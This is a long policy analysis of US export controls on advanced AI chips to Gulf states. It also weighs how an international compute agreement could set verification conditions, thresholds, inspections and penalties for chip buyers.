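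In January 2025 BIS extended the rule for advanced chips to production anywhere in the world that has a qualifying American connection, as the law firm Covington explains. BIS has since scrapped most of the package that contained this change but kept the worldwide reach, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters of chips that fall under American law need a licence only for the destinations, customers and uses that BIS specifies. A chip going to France, for example, falls under American law, but the exporter can normally ship it without a licence.

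Washington relies more on its allies to control chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended US controls on foreign-made equipment bound for China, but exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which had introduced their own restrictions in 2023 after US pressure. Both governments therefore already have the legal power to license such exports, but they created it to slow China's chipmaking and have never used it to set terms for the Gulf.

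### Whether a condition could hold without Washington

If a later American administration waived a compute agreement's verification requirement for a favoured Gulf customer, the other parties would first need Taiwan's help to keep withholding chips. Taiwan issues its own export permits, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. If Taiwanese law required proof of verification before a large shipment to the Gulf, an American waiver would not release chips made in Taiwan.

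But TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, and Washington could direct some of that output to the Gulf. South Korea would then have to join, because those chips still need memory and Micron could not quickly replace the Korean supply. Over a longer period, Japan and the Netherlands could limit how fast American factories grow.

Such a coalition is technically possible but politically very unlikely. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and they would have to refuse goods to an American partner against American wishes. The other suppliers would be more useful in making the condition harder to waive, which they could do by writing it into their own law while Washington still supports it. That would also make the condition look less like a purely American demand. Any complete arrangement would have to include China, since none of these governments can stop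 Huawei from selling its own chips.

### The first demands, 2023 and 2024

In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had begun to require licences to export its best chips to some Middle Eastern countries. That October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made this a general rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Exporters now needed a licence to ship advanced chips to several groups of countries. One group, D:4, covers states that raise missile-technology concerns, and it included the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

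BIS decides which chips count as advanced using a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main cut-off is 4,800, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and scores 4,992, just above the cut-off. Its successor, the H100, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and scores about 15,800.

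The licence requirement gave Washington something to bargain with, and G42, an Emirati company, was the first Gulf company to make large concessions. It had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies. In December 2023 its chief executive said that it would phase out Chinese hardware, and its investment fund then sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies signed an assurance agreement negotiated with the US and Emirati governments. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its operations and to accept controls on who could use the American technology. Smith said that Microsoft could enforce the terms through arbitration in London.

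In this arrangement a private company did much of the supplier state's work. Microsoft had the contract, the seat on the board and day-to-day knowledge of the data centres, while Washington could refuse further chips if it was dissatisfied with what it learned. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration, and had since received permission for the equivalent of 60,400 more. The arrangement worked for the companies, but other governments had no part in it and no right to see the results.

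The Bureau of Industry and Security then tried to standardise such approvals. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let data centres abroad qualify in advance, so that exporters could supply them without a licence for each order. The host government also had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe and secure (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). This came closest of all the American measures to the nuclear practice of asking the buyer's government, as well as the company, for a commitment, although the commitment was made to only one supplier and covered only the goods it had sold.

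### The abandoned quotas and the agreements of 2025

In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The rule would have required licences for the most advanced chips worldwide, with broad exemptions for 18 close allies. Most other countries, including the three Gulf states, would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that signed a security arrangement with Washington could have doubled its quota. Large American cloud companies could have built outside the quotas if they kept most of their computing at home or in allied countries.

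This was the most explicit offer so far of more chips in return for a government's commitments, but BIS never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

During Donald Trump's visit to the Gulf that week, the UAE agreed to align its national-security regulations with American ones, including protections against diversion, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. A preliminary understanding reportedly allowed the UAE up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Saudi Arabia launched Humain, which announced a first order of 18,000 GB300s, Nvidia's newest chips at the time.

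The two state-backed companies, G42 and Humain, did not get a large approval of their own until 19 November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorised each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. The department did not publish the detailed terms, so outsiders cannot tell how often the companies must report, whether American officials may enter the buildings or what would count as a breach.

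These approvals were large compared with the abandoned quotas. The processor in a GB300 does about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 60,000. The total for 35,000 of them is 2.1 billion, more than two and a half times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole country by 2027. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer chips' advantage, because developers use 4-bit arithmetic more for running models than for training them. Even so, Washington had clearly moved from rationing chips by country to setting terms for chosen companies.

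### The UAE rule of July 2026

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, with partners mostly in A and countries of concern in D. On 10 July 2026 it took the UAE out of D:3 and D:4, which cover chemical and biological weapons and missile technology, and put it in A:5, a group of close partners. Its reasons in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) include the UAE's help in the American campaign against Iran, its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States and its own export controls. BIS already has an export control officer in the country to watch for diversion. Freifeld also pointed to the revenue that American technology firms could expect.

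Membership of A:5 would normally have ended the licence requirement for chips, but BIS kept it for the UAE and exempted entities on an approved list. A shipment is exempt only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. The list includes UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or the agencies' contractors. G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 are the only Emirati companies on it. The rest are eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

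The approval sets no limit on the number of chips. The government agencies and the American companies, but not G42 or Core42, may also use Strategic Trade Authorization, a standing permission for other sensitive goods such as security cameras for data centres. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, still needs licences, although BIS has said it intends to review its applications favourably.

Other companies can apply to BIS. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS assesses the applicant's past conduct and ability to comply. None of these officials has to consider whether an international body can inspect the applicant's sites.

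The rule requires few promises from a buyer of chips. Strategic Trade Authorization involves certifications, notices and record-keeping, but those duties apply to the other goods, for which G42 is not eligible. Approved entities must still follow the general limits on end uses and end users, so G42 could not pass chips to a Chinese company. More detailed duties come from earlier approvals. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that some Emirati companies had already built compliance systems to meet American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion. The rule does not settle whether those duties continue for chips that no longer need a licence.

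G42 and Core42 will automatically lose their approval on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless they have become American companies by then or BIS gives notice of a change. If they have not, they must apply to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define what becoming an American company means. A new parent company in Delaware might be enough, or BIS might require American ownership and control.

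The rule sets no expiry date for the government agencies or the American companies, and no procedure for removing an entity that breaks its terms. BIS could still change the list quickly, since it can amend export regulations without advance notice or public comment. But removing G42 or an Emirati ministry from a published list would be politically difficult because it would openly rebuke an ally. When a buyer needs a licence for each large order, an official can quietly delay the next one.

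### Saudi Arabia and Qatar still need permission

The July rule moved only the UAE. Saudi Arabia and Qatar remained subject to the licence requirement for group D:4, and there is no equivalent list for their companies. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template for other Gulf states, but the Qatari deal four months later set a numerical ceiling instead of giving listed companies open-ended approval.

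In November 2025 Humain planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, but its known approval from that month covers about 6 per cent of them. It needed further permission for the rest, which gave Washington repeated opportunities to add terms. Qatar's allowance is larger relative to what it is building, so a supplier would have less to offer it before 2028. The UAE government already has licence-free access, and G42 has it until April 2027. Supplier states would therefore now find it hardest to impose a new condition through ordinary licensing on the UAE, which has the largest project.

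### Licences for renting to Chinese companies

Until late 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). In May 2025 it warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a model trained for a Chinese company would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial training remained largely outside the controls.

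The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, goes much further. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country in group D:5. That group contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

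"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. At about 15,800 TPP per H100, that is roughly 760 H100s, or about 200 of the processors used in a GB300. The threshold applies to the computing power available to the customers in question, so a much larger data centre needs no licence under this provision if it serves nobody from those countries.

Frontier training uses far more than 760 chips, which would need about 42 years for the illustrative training run that a hundred thousand chips could finish in four months. The rule therefore reaches customers far below the frontier, who might be adapting an existing model or running one for many users. The approvals Humain and G42 received in November 2025 each allowed enough chips to pass the threshold about 175 times over.

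The drafters tried to block the obvious ways to evade the control. According to Morrison Foerster, an operator must add together the capacity of data centres that share resources and balance work between them as a unified whole. This would matter in the UAE if the authorities split the 5-GW campus across many sites. The control also covers a later change of use, so a data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence before it gives a Chinese firm capacity above the threshold. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies.

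Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users, are exempt. The exemption spares a large and fairly harmless business, but it makes compliance harder to check because the same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day. An operator can't tell these uses apart from customer records alone and has to know something about the work itself.

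The data-centre control applies everywhere. Approved entities in the UAE are not exempt, because BIS placed it among the end-use controls that the July rule had expressly left in force for them. The American companies in the UAE must also comply. The November rule exempts American-headquartered firms from a separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, firms using this exemption must file monthly reports. The exemption does not cover renting computing power to Chinese companies.

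| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to receive advanced chips | Not for approved entities; required for everyone else | Required | Required |
| Published quantity | No ceiling in the July rule | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain in the November 2025 approval | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 |
| Next known date | G42 and Core42 approvals expire on 6 April 2027 | None published | The allowance ends in 2028 |
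| Renting above the threshold to Chinese companies | Needs a licence, even for approved entities | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |

BIS presented the new licence requirements as additions to the existing ones, so the UAE list presumably continues unchanged. The November rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. In July, BIS had used that rule's worldwide licence requirement to keep control of the most powerful chips going to the UAE.

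For Gulf governments, the most important part may be a warning to states. Commerce intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. A lower status would put the UAE's place in A:5 at risk. Earlier terms fell mainly on companies, but this warning means a government could be penalised for failing to supervise the operators on its territory. The nuclear condition also makes companies' ability to buy depend on their state's conduct.

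The rule also shows who in Washington would have to approve an agreement condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan it was the first BIS rule they had seen that BIS had not written. Treasury Secretary Bessent has also been the American spokesman on the AI dialogue with China. The people setting the terms for Gulf chips are therefore close to the talks that might produce a compute agreement, although nobody has yet connected the two.

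### What an international inspector could use

Since 2023, G42, Humain and Qatar have all let a foreign government influence how they run their data centres in return for chips they could not buy elsewhere in comparable quality and quantity. This refutes the objection that Gulf states would never accept such influence.

The evidence is weaker for an agreement that includes China. All these concessions went to the United States, which also supplies the Gulf with weapons and military protection. Abu Dhabi may let an American official see a list of the ministries that rent its chips, but refuse to show it to an inspector from a body that answers to both Beijing and Washington. Most of the detailed terms are also secret, so the buyers may have conceded less than the announcements imply.

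None of these arrangements gives an international inspector any rights. BIS and the supplier companies receive the reports. American law keeps export-licence information confidential, so the US government could share it with a new verification body only if the Secretary of Commerce decided that releasing it was in the national interest. Even if the host government consented, the operator would need new contracts or licence terms that allowed it to share its records.

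American terms also have the wrong coverage for an agreement, because they apply only to American technology, much as item-by-item safeguards applied to a particular imported reactor. BIS has warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend chips, but it has no system for inspecting a site that contains them. G42 removed its Huawei equipment, which went further than inspection would have, but only within one company. *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (The Week, 2026) reports that Chinese-built infrastructure and data links still operate elsewhere in the region.

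Some of the existing arrangements would still save an inspectorate years of work. Operators now have reason to record where their chips are, who owns their customers and how much computing power each customer receives, and the November rule sets a common unit for measuring that power. An agreement could require the same records for every large site and every customer, including American ones. The supplier states could add that requirement to the next licence for Humain. The approvals for the eight American companies in the UAE have no end date, so Washington would have to amend the list or pass a domestic law to apply the requirement to them.

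## Writing the condition: scope, checks and consequences

No government has published the text of an agreement condition that a supplier state could put into Humain's next licence. Researchers have written four designs that a drafter could start from. All four place the main obligation on the buyer's government, but they differ in how much that government must open to inspection and what it loses by refusing.

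### Four published designs

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier training and check whether governments apply them. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a state that the agency had not found compliant, though a state could qualify later. Belfield would build up to this in phases, starting with a registry of chips with unique identifiers. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start the registry. Random audits and security features on the chips would follow, and members would refuse supply only in the last phase.

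Belfield warned that the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips but have no effective system for regulating frontier AI, "could chafe if their access to advanced AI chips is limited". Belfield replies to critics that export controls already affect the whole market and both American parties support them, so buyers face restrictions either way. That was a fair answer in 2024, but since July 2026 approved entities in the UAE have received chips without a licence, so a new condition would restrict access they already have.

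In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) says more about what members would receive. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and together keep high-risk systems from non-members. The benefits might include subsidised use of AI models, computing capacity or cash. Non-members would lose access to chips and possibly to cloud computing, and members that broke the rules could be expelled. O'Keefe warns that a state could collect its share of chips and models and then leave.

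*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, while national regulators dealt with the companies. The design is modelled on civil aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering, where international bodies judge how well a country regulates an industry. A state without the expertise to monitor its companies could ask the organisation to do it. Other states could stop exporting chips to uncertified jurisdictions and ban imports from them of goods made with AI. Under those measures, an uncertified Gulf state that hoped to sell AI services abroad would lose customers as well as suppliers. The UAE has been through something similar. The Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body that the design partly draws on, put it under increased monitoring in 2022 and released it in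 2024.

The strictest design is a complete draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a halt to the development of AI that would far surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. Under Article VI, chip sales between parties have a presumption of approval. Sales to non-parties have a presumption of denial, so officials refuse them unless there is a reason to approve. Each party must put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites and accept continuous monitoring there. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that dozens of existing models exceed. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty is missing. A government that does not want a halt could still use the articles on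 chips, which are far more detailed than anything in the other designs.

| Design | What the buyer's government must accept | What it loses by refusing | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Regulation of frontier training to international standards, and tracking of chips | Large orders of the most advanced chips | An international agency |
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | Safety regulation, and help in denying dangerous AI to non-members | Chips, and possibly cloud computing and some models | International experts, other members and national intelligence services |
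| Certification by Trager and colleagues | National regulation good enough to earn a certificate | Chips, and markets for goods made with its AI | An international organisation checks the state, which checks its companies |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Caps on training, limits on research, and monitoring of every sizeable cluster | AI chips and chipmaking equipment, with rare exceptions | A joint technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors |

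A Gulf government could reasonably ask why inspectors should enter a data centre in Riyadh but not one in Texas. There has never been a good answer to the same objection to the nuclear treaty, which lets five states keep their weapons. Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China under the same training limits and monitoring as everyone else, but only those two would initially sit on the council that holds the vetoes. Trager and colleagues, by contrast, would give board seats to states without frontier AI. If the supplier states accepted no checks at home, a Gulf government would be right to call the arrangement discriminatory.

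### One order, one site or the whole country

A condition on a single order is the easiest to write. The exporter knows the serial numbers, the buyer opens one hall to inspectors, and the host government may not need a new law. But such a condition, like item-by-item safeguards, covers only what the supplier has sold.

A condition on the site would cover every chip at an address, whoever made it. Inspectors already in the building can count the older racks with little extra effort. The condition would prevent the operator from running a prohibited job in the next hall, but not at another site across town.

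Only a full-scope condition, covering the whole country, deals with that problem. It takes more work because inspectors must also look for undeclared clusters. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, given their size and power use, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure whether sites with 1,000 could be found, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Even the underground sites that the UAE is considering would draw power and give off heat, which could help reveal them.

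A drafter could therefore bind the whole country from the start but begin with the largest sites. Scher and colleagues mention a timetable in which parties declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100s within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 within the following thirty days. But this would give a government more time to hide the smaller sites.

The text must also settle what to do about military computing. Trager and colleagues leave military AI out because they expect states to regulate companies long before they regulate their armies. In the UAE that exemption could be very large, because the American list of approved entities includes the armed forces, and the national security adviser controls G42. An operator might also relabel a cluster as military to qualify for the exemption. Scher and colleagues offer a better solution. They keep sensitive sites inside the agreement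 but use more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors there.

### Which chips, and how many

A clause that names chip models will soon be out of date. One that uses a measure of performance, such as BIS's TPP, lasts longer and applies to any manufacturer. Scher and colleagues add up the performance of all the chips connected in a cluster, because they see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced processors. Adding up performance also stops a buyer from avoiding the rule with many weaker chips.

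Scher and colleagues' minimum of 16 H100s comes to about 253,000 TPP, and the hardware cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. BIS set its November threshold for renting to Chinese companies about 47 times higher, at 12 million TPP, or 760 H100s. The better figure depends on the training limit the agreement is meant to protect. Running at half their maximum 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while 760 could do it in about 15 days. Even 760 H100s would need decades to perform 10²⁷ operations. BIS's threshold would therefore be far too loose for the treaty Scher and colleagues want, but strict enough for an agreement that capped only the very largest runs.

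A low threshold also covers many more sites, including universities and oil companies. For a first agreement with a high cap, 12 million TPP would be a sensible starting point, since Gulf operators with Chinese customers already have to measure their capacity against it.

The threshold would have to fall over time as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threshold of 760 H100s would have to drop to about 84 after two years to give the same assurance. The clause should therefore say who can change the threshold. In their draft, the head of the technical body can change it immediately for thirty days in an emergency, after which the United States and China must both agree.

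### Chips already in the country

Exempting installed chips would make the condition easier to accept. The buyer paid for them under different terms, and they will matter less as they age. But Washington's existing approvals for Microsoft, Qatar and others could make the exempt stock large before any agreement is reached.

Scher and colleagues would allow no exemptions. Each party would have to list its existing clusters within 120 days and update the list every 90 days. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips a country has, regardless of how many monitored ones it has.

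One compromise would be to require the buyer to declare the serial numbers and locations of its old chips before the first new delivery, and leave inspection until later. This declaration would prevent the kind of dispute that arose over China's reactors at Chashma. Existing American records could not replace it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that licence applications and export filings show what exporters have shipped over the years, which may differ from what is on site now. BIS already requires inventory logs and half-yearly reports from data centres approved under its Validated End User scheme, so a format for the declaration exists.

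### Customers in other countries

A state that cannot buy chips can try to rent them. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described cloud access as a path of least resistance around controls on physical chips. BIS restricted this access for Chinese companies in November, but its rule classifies customers by where they are headquartered. A compute agreement that included China would have to base its limits on the work customers run instead. It would prohibit an American company from exceeding the training limit in Abu Dhabi but allow a Chinese retailer to run a permitted model there.

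The most natural arrangement makes the host government answerable for all work done on chips in its territory. Scher and colleagues would let customers from non-party states rent chips in member countries, because inspectors would already be monitoring those chips. They also mention the stricter option of banning such rentals. A ban would stop a state that refused the agreement from remotely using chips it could not import, but Gulf operators would lose foreign customers. Limiting how much computing power each of these customers can rent would keep most of the business and still prevent a large training run.

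An American condition of this kind would have a firmer legal basis if a statute authorized it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS express power over remote use of advanced chips.

### Who inspects

An international inspectorate for data centres could take a long time to build. As Belfield notes, the IAEA did not have its model agreement on full inspections until thirteen years after its founding.

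BIS could start soonest, since it already has legal powers and an officer in the UAE. But it is short of staff and its technology is outdated. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough. It is unclear whether China would trust monitoring run by the United States. The suppliers know the hardware best, but they profit from the sales that a bad report would stop.

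Private auditors could add inspectors faster than a government agency could. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposes accrediting firms to visit data centres at random, check the number of servers against the records and examine a few closely. No accreditation scheme exists yet. An auditor that depended on fees from G42 would have a reason to be lenient, so a common fund should pay the auditors.

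Trager and colleagues would leave company inspections to the national regulator and have outsiders assess the regulator. This keeps foreign inspectors away from company secrets, but it works badly where the same people regulate and own the industry, as they may in Abu Dhabi. Scher and colleagues propose much more direct oversight, requiring inspectors from both the United States and China to be on site and give written approval before any training run above 10²² operations.

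A first Gulf condition would probably work best with private auditors, accredited by all the parties, who report to a small joint secretariat. The parties could set this up much sooner than a new agency like the IAEA, and no government would have to rely on another's inspectors.

Operators will worry about commercial secrets, as American pharmaceutical companies did when they lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. But serial numbers, chip counts and electricity use reveal little about a company's AI models. Belfield suggests that inspectors look only at randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors see training code and data but not remove storage devices. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative,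 describes a more ambitious option that would first have to be built, a data centre verified by both sides where software could check sensitive records and report only the result.

### Refusal and breach

A presumption of denial gives officials discretion, which lets them approve a hospital's order but also invites exceptions for favoured customers. A ban on orders above a fixed quantity, with smaller orders unrestricted, would leave less room for such exceptions. Supplier countries could put more pressure on a country that refuses verification by also restricting its access to cloud computing or banning imports of its AI services, but both measures would require cooperation from many countries that make no chips.

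The condition should set several levels of penalty for breaches, because a late inventory report and a hidden cluster should not have the same penalty. Scher and colleagues include a useful intermediate measure: if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about how a site uses its chips, the operator must switch them off until they can. This requires no proof of cheating and gives the operator a strong reason to supply the missing information quickly. Expulsion, which O'Keefe suggests for non-compliant members, should come last because it also ends the inspectors' access.

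Suppliers may prefer to overlook a breach. Trager and colleagues propose that each member must write the trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. Enforcement, which normally requires governments to act together, would then be the default, and they would have to act together to avoid it. That would make a quiet waiver difficult, though it would not prevent an open one like India's. A separate problem is how much force any of these penalties would keep once a buyer had its chips.

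### Checks that could start within about a year

Avellar and Grunewald describe ten checks that BIS, exporters or accredited auditors could introduce within about a year. They designed the checks for American export controls but expect that the same measures could also help monitor an international agreement. They rated the effectiveness of each check by judgement rather than by testing.

| Check | Who could carry it out | Cost and intrusion | Main weakness |
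|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the chips are** | | | |
| Tracing a sample through shipping papers | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Low, with no entry to the site | Forged papers and resale through intermediaries |
| On-site inspection | Auditor or BIS | High, with physical entry | Fake equipment; too expensive as a routine |
| Fixed cameras | Auditor or BIS | Moderate, with entry for installation | AI-generated video |
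| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Auditor or BIS, with site staff holding the camera | Moderate | Staging by the staff |
| Random requests to send in a chip | Auditor or BIS chooses; owner ships | Moderate, with secure storage and trained staff | Swapped identifiers; needs a registry |
| Location from network delay | Chipmaker builds it; exporter or owner runs it | Low | Blind until someone installs the chip |
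| **Who uses them** | | | |
| Research into customers and their owners | Exporter or auditor | Low to moderate | Hidden ownership; works only before the sale |
| Audit of the exporter's customer research | Auditor, with BIS reviewing | Low | Exporter may leave out a customer |
| **What they are used for** | | | |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Exporter, cloud provider or auditor | Low | Front companies |
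| Audit of computing supplied to each customer | Cloud provider, with an auditor or BIS reviewing | Moderate, with access to usage records | Customer may split work between providers |

On-site inspection provides some of the best evidence, but operators can still fool inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the men showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check in advance who will meet them and to make sure the machines work.

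Random return requests make a site visit unnecessary. The auditor picks serial numbers from a registry, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby office, which Avellar and Grunewald imagine as an American embassy or consulate. An international agreement would need a neutral address. The sample can be small. If 1 per cent of a buyer's chips are missing, 300 random requests have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and if 10 per cent are missing, 29 requests give the same chance. Operators are already used to removing chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia processors found that about 0.45 per cent a year needed replacing, which would mean 450 replacements a year at a site with 100,000 chips. Another 300 requests a year would add noticeably to the work but would not disrupt the site.

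The cheapest continuous check estimates a chip's distance from a trusted server by timing its replies. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds can be at most 200 km away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Shenzhen, some 6,000 km from Abu Dhabi, would need at least 60 milliseconds to answer a server there. Delaying the reply only makes the chip appear farther away. A smuggler could make a chip appear slightly closer by using a private fibre link, because the system's estimates assume slower, ordinary internet routes. Taking over the trusted servers would let the smuggler misstate the chip's location by much more.

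Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location verification would cost under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have made a basic version work on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version for newer chips. The Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

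The method can show which region a chip is in, but not which building. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned technical proposal, cites median errors of under 100 km in research with dense networks of servers. That is accurate enough to distinguish Abu Dhabi from China, but it may not distinguish Doha from Saudi Arabia, whose border is less than 100 km away. If the UAE spreads its campus across the country, inspectors will need another way to tell which site holds which chips.

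Checks on customers are mostly paperwork. The exporter collects the names of owners, directors and major shareholders, then compares them with American sanctions and export-control lists. Commercial software can search for concealed links, but only in the records it has.

The most useful check on what customers do is an audit of how much computing each one receives. The provider multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed in use and the time in seconds. If a customer runs 2,000 chips for 90 days at 40 per cent of a maximum speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the total is about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The provider would then know that a training run above 10²⁴ operations was possible, but not whether the customer was training one large model or answering millions of questions with an old one.

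Timing is a more serious weakness. Avellar and Grunewald suggest two reports a year, but that customer would pass 10²⁴ operations after about two weeks, perhaps five months before the next report. An agreement with a low cap would need monthly reports or an immediate alert when a customer approached the limit.

Avellar and Grunewald wrote before the November rule and treated these audits as a tool for the future, but operators now have a reason to start them. G42 is also developing a system to make the use of computing more transparent within Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. An inspectorate might be able to use the system's records, provided someone other than G42 could test them.

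### Mechanisms still in development

Network-delay checks use identity keys that advanced chips already contain. Other proposals would restrict what a chip can do. A chip might stop working without a regularly renewed electronic licence, connect to other chips too slowly for frontier training, or need approval from several parties before starting a large run.

Such features could replace many visits, but they are not ready for an agreement among rivals. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing versions able to withstand covert attacks by capable states would take two to five years. They think technicians could add them to existing chips in one or two years, if the parties already knew where the chips were. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, warns in its *Summary* (2026) that today's chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced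 government. A feature that satisfies BIS may not satisfy other parties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues more generally that a treaty body needs different things from hardware than a national regulator does.

The suppliers could encourage the development of chip security features in the meantime. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes tighter controls only for chips that lack approved features, which would give Nvidia and its competitors a commercial reason to add them. A Gulf clause should not depend on features that do not yet exist, but it could commit the buyer to accept them on later deliveries once the parties' technical body has approved them. Adding that commitment later would require a new negotiation, which could stall as the one over the Additional Protocol did.

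### A clause for an imagined buyer

Suppose a Gulf state orders 50,000 GB300s for a new campus. It already has 20,000 A100s at a second site and ten of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems, each with 384 Ascend chips, at a third. A university has another 40 A100s. The agreement uses the threshold of 16 H100s from the draft by Scher and colleagues. A shipment-only clause might read:

> The Supplier State shall permit delivery of the 50,000 processors only after the Buyer State has declared where it will install them. The Buyer State shall keep them at that site and shall admit the inspectors to count them and examine records of their use.

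A full-scope clause would need a little more:

> The Supplier State shall permit delivery only after the Buyer State has declared every computing cluster on its territory, or under its control elsewhere, with a total processing performance above 253,000, regardless of who made the chips or when they arrived. The Buyer State shall admit the inspectors to each cluster, and to any place where they have reason to suspect an undeclared one. If the Buyer State refuses entry, or does not explain a discrepancy within 30 days, the Supplier State shall suspend deliveries.

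| The buyer's chips | Shipment-only clause | Full-scope clause |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 new GB300s | Covered | Covered |
| 20,000 older A100s | Missed | Covered |
| Ten CloudMatrix 384 systems with 3,840 Ascend chips | Missed | Covered |
| 40 A100s at the university | Missed | Missed, because 51 would be needed to pass the threshold |

The training limit again determines how much the gaps in the shipment-only clause matter. At 40 per cent of their maximum 16-bit speed, the 20,000 A100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than five days, so the clause would be useless if that were the limit. They would need almost 13 years to perform 10²⁷, so the clause might be enough for now under a limit that high, but the buyer could keep adding Ascend chips without telling anyone.

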